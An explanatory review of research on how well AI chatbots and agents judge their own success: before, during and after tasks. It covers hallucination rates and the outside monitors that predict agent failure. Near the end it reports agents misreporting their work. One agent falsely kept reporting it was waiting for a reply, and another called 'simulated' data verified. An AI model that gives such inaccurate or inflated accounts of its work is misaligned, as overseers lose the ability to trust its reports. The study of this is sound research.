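An agent should be able to judge its performance on a task better after working on it than before. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, tested whether people's and chatbots' estimates improve in this way. In three of their studies, participants predicted their score after a short practice round, did the task without learning which answers were right, and then estimated their score. Between 110 and 164 people took part in each study, and each chatbot did the task 30 or 100 times.

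One task was to identify quick sketches, another was to answer trivia questions with two options, and the last was to answer questions about grades, course ratings and shop prices at an unnamed university. Each cell shows the average prediction, the actual score and the estimate made afterwards.

| Participant | Sketches (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University questions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 / 12.4 / 12.9 | 11.2 / 11.5 / 9.7 | 18.0 / 15.5 / 16.7 |
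| ChatGPT | 13.2 / 12.5 / 16.1 | 17.1 / 13.8 / 17.2 | 22.7 / 16.3 / 22.9 |
| Gemini | 10.0 / 0.9 / 14.4 | 14.8 / 9.8 / 16.5 | 17.8 / 16.7 / 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 14.1 / 16.2 / 15.1 | 18.9 / 19.3 / 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 14.8 / 13.2 / 13.7 | 18.0 / 14.1 / 17.5 |

Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in twenty but afterwards estimated that it had identified fourteen. ChatGPT and Gemini raised their estimates after every task, though ChatGPT barely did so on trivia. Sonnet also raised its estimates, which made them more accurate on trivia but turned an underestimate into an overestimate on the university questions. Haiku lowered its estimates on both tasks and became more accurate. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the researchers' university, that only the humans seemed able to adjust, which overlooks Haiku's improvement.

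The evidence that people learned from the experience is also weaker than it first looks. People lowered their average estimate after all three tasks, which clearly improved their accuracy on the sketches and perhaps on the university questions. On trivia, however, they ended up expecting a score below the 11 expected from random guessing. The same pattern would appear if people tended to become more modest after a hard task. People also weren't generally better than the models at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their AUROC on individual trivia questions was 0.50, compared with 0.65 for Sonnet. On the sketches it was 0.79, about the same as ChatGPT's 0.76.

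### Guessing in late 2026

The chatbots in those studies are now old. For current models, one of the best sources on related behavior is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge built for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The test began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and models may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' launch post, also titled *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

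The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, the firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also lists 4% for Carbon at medium effort.

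A model that knows more facts does not necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 12% of Fable's answers are wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, would then be roughly 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%.

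Guessing is related to calibration, since a model needs some sense of what it knows to decline the right questions, but the hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration. If two models have the same perfectly calibrated estimates, but one answers whenever it has at least a 20% chance of being right and the other only above 80%, the first will have a much higher hallucination rate. The rate also leaves out correct answers, so it can't show whether confidence matches success.

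A model's decision about whether to answer can conflict with its stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues scored small Qwen2.5 models one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. Under these rules, answering scores higher on average than passing when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The models still passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated a confidence of at least 90% in response to a separate prompt.

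### What changes when the answer becomes a trajectory

Agents also judge their own success, but they must assess a whole trajectory rather than a single answer. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) apply P(True) and other question-answering methods to trajectories, and warn that each method needs to be tested again in this setting. The change from answers to trajectories affects what confidence refers to and what evidence the agent has for it.

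An error in one step carries into later steps, as when the agent correcting the sales report starts from the wrong spreadsheet. Small risks also add up. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so an agent that was 98% confident in each step and equally confident in the whole task would be overconfident about the task by 31 percentage points. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so their true success rate is harder to calculate.

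Ten sampled answers to a trivia question either agree or disagree, apart from differences in wording. Agents' actions are harder to interpret because a task can often be completed in several ways. Two agents can edit a report differently and both succeed, so disagreement between their actions is weak evidence of failure. Similarly, a low probability for the next action may mean only that several actions would work equally well.

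An agent can get feedback from its environment by running a program or reopening a saved file, whereas the participants in the study by Cash and colleagues could not find out which answers were right. New information can change confidence a great deal, even in a model that was not trained to use it this way. In one of Kadavath and colleagues' examples, P(IK) for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when they added an encyclopedia article containing the answer.

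The agent also produces much of the evidence it judges by. It chooses which files to open and which tests to run, and Bouchard and Chauhan note that its closing message is often only a self-report of what it did. In a small experiment resembling this situation, Kadavath and colleagues gave the P(IK) model math problems with hints, some of which were the underlying model's own worked solutions that had reached wrong answers. These hints produced lower estimates than correct ones did, but they still partly misled the model.

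## Experiments that ask agents before and after the task

In a February 2026 study, Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates made before and after attempts at 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks are fairly large, requiring changes to an average of 107 lines of code across four files, and some attempts ran for about 15 minutes.

GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. Fresh copies of the same model, all with read-only access, made the estimates. One did so before the attempt, another after reviewing the finished change, and a third after reviewing it with instructions to look for bugs first.

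The table gives 95% intervals for AUROC where the researchers report them.

| Model and success rate | When asked | Average estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) |
| | After, bug-finding | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
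| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, bug-finding | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
| | After, bug-finding | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

Every average estimate is at least 20 percentage points above the success rate. Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Like GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini and Claude had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of their own success rate would have had (0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude).

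### Why seeing the finished change may not help

In this experiment, reviewers that had seen the finished change separated successes from failures slightly worse than those that had only read the task, even though they had more information. This was true for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewer anchors on a plausible-looking change and no longer accounts for what makes the task hard.

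Their example is a task from qutebrowser, a web browser, that called for a new dark-mode setting. The estimate before the attempt was a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software underneath, and the agent had no reference to look it up in. The reviewer who saw the finished code thought its logic was sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the change failed.

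Another possible explanation is that pooled AUROC is higher when estimates track task difficulty, and an agent that sees only the task has to think about difficulty. A reviewer instead looks for faults in a particular change, and faults are easy to miss by reading alone. With one attempt per task, the data can't separate this explanation from anchoring.

The difference may also be chance. The intervals overlap almost completely, and if seeing the change made no difference, the early estimate would still come out ahead for all three models one time in eight. The models also worked on the same 100 tasks, so their results aren't three independent tests. Kaddour and colleagues state without qualification in their conference abstract that early estimates discriminate better, but in the preprint they write only that this "tends" to happen. The data do support the weaker but still surprising claim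 that seeing the finished change brought no clear benefit.

### Asking for bugs

With the ordinary review prompt, the reviewer must estimate the probability that the change is correct. With the bug-finding prompt, it must look for problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving that estimate. The bug-finding prompt lowered ECE by 0.12 to 0.13 for each model. It also roughly doubled the number of steps per review, from 12.7 to 23.4, and the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52.

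Some of that extra work uncovered real faults. In one task from Open Library, an online book catalog, search results lacked an identifier, so the agent added it to the list of fields that the search fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave this one-line change, which failed, an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25%, because it followed the data further and noticed that a later function would leave the field out of the results anyway. But on another failed task, the bug-finding reviewer estimated 85%, not much below the ordinary reviewer's 92%.

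The prompt could lower ECE without helping a reviewer recognize bad work, because these agents failed most of the time and gave high estimates, so lowering all the estimates would improve calibration. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the prompt lowered estimates for successful and for failed changes. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompt affected both equally.

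| Model | Drop for successes | Drop for failures | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

The bug-finding prompt made GPT-5.2-Codex more pessimistic about everything. Recalibration also lowers the estimates, with almost no compute, and its ECE of 0.01 was far better than the prompt's 0.30. Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they fitted the recalibration on separate tasks. If they used the same 100 tasks, an ECE near zero was almost guaranteed, but the recalibrated estimates should still have an ECE well below 0.30 on new tasks of similar difficulty.

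For Gemini and Claude, the prompt may have added real information, since the estimates fell further for failures than for successes and AUROC rose, but neither difference is statistically significant. Across the three models combined, a team that accepted every change with an estimate of 70% or more would let through 72% of the failed changes under ordinary review and 45% under bug-finding review.

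The researchers also tried combining the estimates from before and after the attempt. Taking the lower of the two reduced ECE to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.31 for Claude, compared with 0.42 and 0.37 for the ordinary review. This improvement is nearly automatic, because the average estimate was too high and taking the lower number can only reduce it. Taking the higher number gave both models their best AUROC, 0.68 and 0.65, but their worst calibration. Agreement between models was also a poor sign of accuracy. Before the attempt, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

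Self-preference can't be the main cause of models' overconfidence, because GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini also overestimated each other's changes in a small test with 25 cases. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own changes a 74% chance of success on average and Gemini's 51%, which the researchers interpret as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's changes higher, at 91%, than its own, at 72%. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded more often in the main experiment, so the ratings may partly reflect better work.

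### Estimates on 1,140 short tasks

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark in which each task is to write one Python function from a description. Differences in discrimination are much easier to detect with this many tasks than with 100, because a model that solved half of them and guessed at random which ones would nearly always have an AUROC within about 0.03 of 0.5.

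The researchers showed each model a coding task and asked for the percentage chance that it would succeed, without asking for a solution. In a separate prompt, they had the model write the function. They warned the models that failing after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake", but all the models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families still overestimated their success rates. Most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed.

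Barkan and colleagues then ordered the models within each family by their scores on general ability tests. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in ability and AUROC tended to rise, although most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that judgment improved across the Claude models than the fall in overconfidence, which would also happen if models succeeded more often but gave the same estimates.

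The models had no tools or hidden reasoning and wrote one function in one go. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of single answers than of agents, and its model-family trends may not hold for longer work.

### Small and large models at the command line

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked for advance estimates on tasks that do need tools, such as configuring systems and repairing code from a command line. They compared two models small enough for a consumer device, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, which is about 80 times as large and one of the strongest models with downloadable weights. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on command-line tasks.

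Each model saw only the task description and gave five estimates, which the researchers averaged. They measured each model's true success rate on each task over 32 attempts. The average estimates below are the success rates plus the reported overconfidence. TBLite has 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 harder ones.

| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Average estimate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
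| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

All three models gave lower estimates on the harder benchmark, and the estimates fell nearly as much as the success rates did. The estimates evidently reflected the greater difficulty of the tasks, but they reflected each model's own limits less well. For one task about authentication on a web connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B's estimate was closer on another task, which it rated at 18% and solved once.

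The table also suggests that stronger models look less overconfident mainly because they complete more tasks. On TBLite, Tmax-9B's success rate was 13 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's and its average estimate was only 3 points lower, so most of the reduction in overconfidence came from the higher success rate. GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite, 0.21, is well below the small models' 0.30 to 0.40, but forecasting its overall success rate for every task would have scored slightly better, at 0.20.

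An estimate made before the task also has to account for conditions the prompt doesn't describe. The researchers told the models only that they would work in "a terminal environment", without describing the harness. Qwen3.5-9B solved 43% of the TBLite tasks in the main harness and 25% in another, OpenHands. The same average estimate of 80% would be about 55 percentage points too high in OpenHands.

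Suvarna and colleagues also tested judgment after the task. Each model read the logs of 32 finished attempts, including commands and output, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1. The researchers then picked the attempt with the highest score. All 32 attempts were at the same task, so knowing which tasks are hard didn't help.

On TBLite, choosing at random among Qwen3.5-9B's attempts succeeds 42% of the time, and a perfect choice would succeed 85% of the time. Using the model's own scores to choose raised the rate to 54%, which is 28% of the possible gain. The next table gives this share for each model judging its own attempts.

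| Model | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28% | 41% |
| Tmax-9B | 23% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74% | 52% |

GLM-5.2 can tell many of its good attempts from its bad ones. It looks much better at this than the ordinary reviews in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, which had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. The tasks and scores differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but one likely reason for the gap is that Suvarna's judges could see what happened when the agent ran its commands, while Kaddour's reviewers had only the code.

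### Newer models

Two other 2026 studies include newer models, but neither compares estimates made before and after the same attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, the latest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. After each task, the same agent rated its confidence with access to its full history.

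Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, though the 26 tasks there allow only rough estimates. It did not improve on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, lists AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, which got 80% of its tasks right, has an AUROC of 0.54.

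Rising accuracy could explain much of the better calibration. An agent that always said it was 85% confident would have an ECE of 0.68 at 16.7% accuracy, the lowest in the tracker. At 80% accuracy its ECE would be 0.05, even though it would be no better at recognizing when it fails. The measured ECE falls similarly, from 0.64 for the least accurate agent to between 0.07 and 0.20 for the four most accurate.

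*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of how agents manage their time, had agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then score their work from 0 to 100. The researchers compared this score with the percentage of hidden tests that the new program passed, so it is a grade for the work rather than a probability of success.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves 20 points too high on average, and their ratings had little to do with how well they had done on a particular program. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated itself too high, giving itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 mostly rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points.

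Opus 5 may not judge its own work more modestly than Opus 4.8 does. Its programs passed 96.8% of the tests on average, compared with 65.1% for Opus 4.8 in the earlier part of the study. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%, which is about what Opus 4.8 gave itself on average. Opus 5 was also overconfident when it failed badly. It scored 7% at rebuilding PHP, a large programming language, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14.5%. Both recognized that the work had gone badly but still guessed around 70%. The researchers collected these self-scores in a preliminary study that did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the newest agents in the paper.

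### Whether the number guides the agent

A probability given at a researcher's request may have little to do with why an agent starts or stops working on a task. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, an estimate of 60% from a fresh copy doesn't show that the working agent was 60% sure when it stopped, or that it considered its chances of success at all.

Barkan and colleagues offer some evidence that stated probabilities do matter. In their contract experiment, a simple cutoff on the stated probability correctly predicted most of the models' decisions to accept or decline. However, the models gave both in the same short reply, with the probability first, so they may have made the decision fit the number.

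An agent's estimate also depends on the prompt. The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 or 12 points whether or not the change worked, and it did not improve their AUROC, so neither the 73% average nor the 61% average can be called the model's real confidence. Differences in overconfidence between studies that used different prompts therefore mean little unless they are large.

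Asking agents about a task can also change how they do it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko at first had agents predict their running time in the same turn as the task, then moved the question to a separate session because asking it in the same turn might affect how long the agents worked. A question about success could similarly prompt an agent to check work it would otherwise have handed over unchecked.

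## Experiments that ask agents during the task

If an agent could tell partway through a task that its attempt was failing, it could start again or ask for help. To test whether agents can tell, Kaddour and colleagues cut the records of their SWE-Bench Pro runs at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps and showed each partial record to a fresh copy of the same model. They told the copy to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause and whether the agent seemed confused, and then to estimate the chance that the run would succeed.

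| Model and success rate | Point in the run | Average estimate | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 25% | 67% | 32 points | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| | 50% | 63% | 28 points | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| | 75% | 47% | 12 points | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 25% | 87% | 65 points | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| | 50% | 80% | 58 points | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| | 75% | 67% | 45 points | 0.54 | 0.64 |
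| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 25% | 58% | 31 points | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| | 50% | 37% | 10 points | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| | 75% | 17% | −10 points | 0.21 | 0.52 |

Confidence fell in 71% of the GPT-5.2-Codex runs and 97% of the Claude runs. The average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout, so the decline did little to show which runs would fail. The only statistically significant difference was that Claude's estimates fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points), the opposite of what would make the decline a useful warning.

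Because the agents usually failed, lower estimates were automatically closer to the truth. Claude's ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21 even though its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. That drop and Gemini's improvement could both be due to chance. With 22 successes among 100 tasks, the AUROC of random guessing has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so guessing would rarely score above 0.64.

Estimates were also higher once the work was finished. Claude gave its runs a 17% chance of success at the 75% mark, but reviewers using the same model gave the finished changes a 61% chance. One plausible reason is that a partial record shows code that doesn't work yet, and the copy counts this against the run. The prompts also differed, so the data can't confirm this explanation.

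### Asking the agent in its own run

Barkan and colleagues had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 70 tool calls that the models rarely reached. The researchers asked each model to estimate its chance of success after every call and again after it submitted its work.

For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agents became familiar with each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher at the end of the task than after the first tool call for only four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off.

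The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the task and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they eventually solved and slowly on tasks they eventually failed. Suppose an agent starts with about 60% confidence on every task. After ten tool calls, its confidence might average 85% on future successes and 65% on future failures, so the two are easy to tell apart. After forty calls, the averages might be 90% and 85%, and many failures would rank above successes.

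Several Sonnet models distinguished success from failure much better again when they reflected on their submitted work. They must therefore have had access to some evidence of failure that did not show in their running estimates.

Reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse, in both overconfidence and AUROC. Barkan and colleagues had also expected them to do better, because they thought training in reasoning would encourage agents to correct course. All ten models are now at least a year old, so this result may not hold for current models.

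### Confidence during a long search

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web for answers. They tested five models with downloadable weights on three benchmarks, giving 15 combinations of model and benchmark. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart contain questions about facts that take persistent searching to find. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions in many fields.

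The agents stated their confidence from 0 to 100 with every search or page visit. The researchers computed four other measures from the probabilities the model assigned to the text it wrote. They checked at each tenth of the run how well each measure separated runs that would end in a correct answer from those that would not.

Halfway through the run, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even at 90% none reached 0.70. Stated confidence was the best of the five measures throughout, and its AUROC jumped to 0.85 at the final step. Combining all five measures did not improve early prediction. Using the agent's lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62.

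The jump occurred because confidence in correct and wrong answers diverged late in the run. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 points higher when the answer was correct and 6 points lower when it was wrong. The agents were still far too confident overall. Only 31% of the runs succeeded, but confidence averaged 77% halfway through and 65% at the end.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early prediction to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a Nobel-winning student, and then combined the clues. Its confidence in these searches, which it later gave up, fell from 70% to 55%. Its confidence rose to 85% after it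 opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer.

Phrases such as "let me try a different approach" appeared in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 detected switches per run. The correlation between confidence and the outcome was below 0.15 before the last switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. This supports the explanation less than it seems to, because nobody can identify the last switch until the run is over, and the steps after it are closer to the end. Confidence might become more informative near the end whether or not the agent had switched.

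The headmaster run also shows why a low AUROC halfway through a search isn't necessarily a failure of judgment. Before the agent found the page, the outcome was undecided, and even an ideal judge could not have ranked such runs well. But an ideal judge would not have averaged 77% confidence when 31% of the runs would succeed.

If the outcome of a search stays open until late, confidence should be more informative in tasks where early actions constrain later ones than in search. Li and colleagues tested this on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks in which agents create and change files. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence.

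| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Confidence was more informative during these tasks, and the agents switched paths much less often. But most of that advantage was already present 20% of the way through the run, and it grew little over the next half of the run. An agent that recognized early which tasks were hard would produce the same pattern, even if it learned little about how its attempt was going.

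### Why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in another

The Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, while the copies in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues grew less confident as they read. One difference is that the Sonnet models were judging plans they had chosen themselves, whereas the fresh copies had not taken the earlier steps and were instructed to look for confusion. Khullar and colleagues found that models rate broken fixes higher when those fixes are in their own earlier output, which would raise the working agent's confidence.

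The tasks and models also differed. SWE-Bench Pro tasks require large changes across several files, and the agents failed most of these tasks, so a reader of those records would have seen more signs of trouble. No model appeared in both experiments, and neither team varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

Confidence does not always rise when agents are asked during their own runs, either. GPT-4o's fell, and Li and colleagues' search agents were on average 12 points less confident at the end than halfway through. The search agents' decline depends on which part of the run is compared with the end. Relative to the average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones. Because about 31% of runs succeeded, these changes nearly cancel out, so final confidence across all runs would be about the same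 as that earlier average.

A rise or fall in average confidence therefore doesn't reliably show whether agents notice failure. The three experiments had more consistent results on other points. Agents were overconfident for most of the run, and the only clear exception was Claude Opus 4.5 at the 75% mark. Seeing more of the work usually did little to help them distinguish runs that would succeed from runs that would fail, at least until the work was nearly done.

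### Hard tasks and failing runs

The modest AUROCs in these experiments may still overstate how well agents notice trouble. All three teams computed them across different tasks, so an agent can raise its AUROC by recognizing which tasks are hard, even if it notices nothing about how its own run is going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used collections in which the same model had attempted the same task several times, to separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the run. They studied monitors, separate programs that read a run in progress and predict its outcome.

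Their largest collection has 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. The monitor in the table used features such as message length, error words and repeated actions. The last row shows a predictor that uses only the same model's failure rate on that task and no information from the run itself.

| Turns of the run seen | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
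| 5 | 77,951 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| None, only the task's failure rate | 80,036 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

After five turns, the monitor's pooled AUROC was 0.69, but its within-task AUROC was only 0.54 (0.5 is chance). After twenty turns, the figures were 0.75 and 0.65. Short runs dropping out could explain part of the increase, so the researchers also tracked only the runs that lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC in those runs still rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so signs of failure in the run itself do accumulate, but slowly.

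In another collection, of 67,074 runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC stayed at chance level, between 0.49 and 0.50, for the first twenty turns, while pooled AUROC was about 0.67. EarlyEval, a published system for ending runs early, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on these tasks before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step and stayed below 0.58 through the end of the run. In the study's simulations, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93.

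Failures were easier to predict in weaker agents. In a collection covering 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Weak agents may fail in more obvious ways, such as repeating an action that does not work. The figures for individual models are rough because the collection contains only 1,000 pairs of a success and a failure by the same model on the same task, an average of about 59 per model.

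These results are for outside monitors. An agent might have information about its own run that a monitor lacks, but there is little evidence that it does. Hathidara trained an agent to state more accurate confidence and found that it learned to predict earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail.

### Using a monitor on a new agent

A monitor trained on some agents may also be wrong about others. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined whether a monitor's confidence stays calibrated on agents outside its training data. The monitor predicts success or failure as soon as its confidence in either reaches 95%, and otherwise makes no prediction. Cao tested it on each of ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, training it on the other nine each time.

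The monitor made a prediction in 2,822 of 4,989 runs. On average, its confidence was 2 percentage points too high when it predicted success and 11 points too high when it predicted failure. The worst usable case was GPT-5 mini, for which the monitor was about 97% confident when it predicted success but was right in 78% of 235 predictions.

Differences in agents' success rates explain some of these errors, since a monitor trained on agents that usually succeed will overestimate a weaker agent's chance of success. Cao corrected for this using each agent's actual success rate, which a user would not know in advance. The correction reduced the error for GPT-5 mini from 19 points to 14. For predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail, the error stayed at about 11 points, though this figure is based on only 41 predictions.

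To find out whether such errors were widespread, Cao held out each of the 45 possible pairs of agents in turn, trained a monitor on the other eight agents, and applied it to both agents in the pair. The typical difference in calibration error between the two agents was 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure. Both were below the 5-point threshold Cao had set in advance for evidence of a broad problem. The errors for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 persisted regardless of which other agents the monitor was trained on.

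They did not clearly recur on TerminalBench, where the monitor's confidence never rose high enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini and its error on Claude Opus 4.6's failures did not meet Cao's criterion for persistence.

The audit suggests that the monitor is well calibrated for new agents on familiar tasks. Its calibration on new tasks could be much worse. All ten agents attempted the same 500 tasks, and the monitor's inputs include the task description, so it may have recognized tasks that other agents had solved.

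### Noticing a particular mistake

An agent can notice a single mistake as well as estimate its overall chance of success. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked them. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed the mistake on the next step and later reopened the airline's site to continue.

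Agents recovered from 55% of the errors on desktop tasks and 33% of those on web tasks. Newer models may be better at recovering. On desktop tasks where all three models tested had made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44%.

When the record showed an agent recognizing an error and then fixing it, the recognition usually came about one step after the error. This figure leaves out errors that agents never fixed, so it is not evidence that agents usually notice their mistakes within a step. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the error went away with no visible sign that the agent had recognized it.

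Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, but only 18% of those on which they recovered from some, about the same as the 21% on which they recovered from none. Hidden mistakes are the larger problem on long tasks. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 command-line coding runs and found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until it was too late to recover. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise attributes failures on long tasks to a single early mistake that the agent rarely catches.

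Errors that an agent doesn't report can still be visible in the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question over a company chat system. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, although the screens it had seen showed what had gone wrong.

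Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering questions, and found that in 68 of them evidence of the error appeared before the run failed. In 41 of those runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent checking an answer noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

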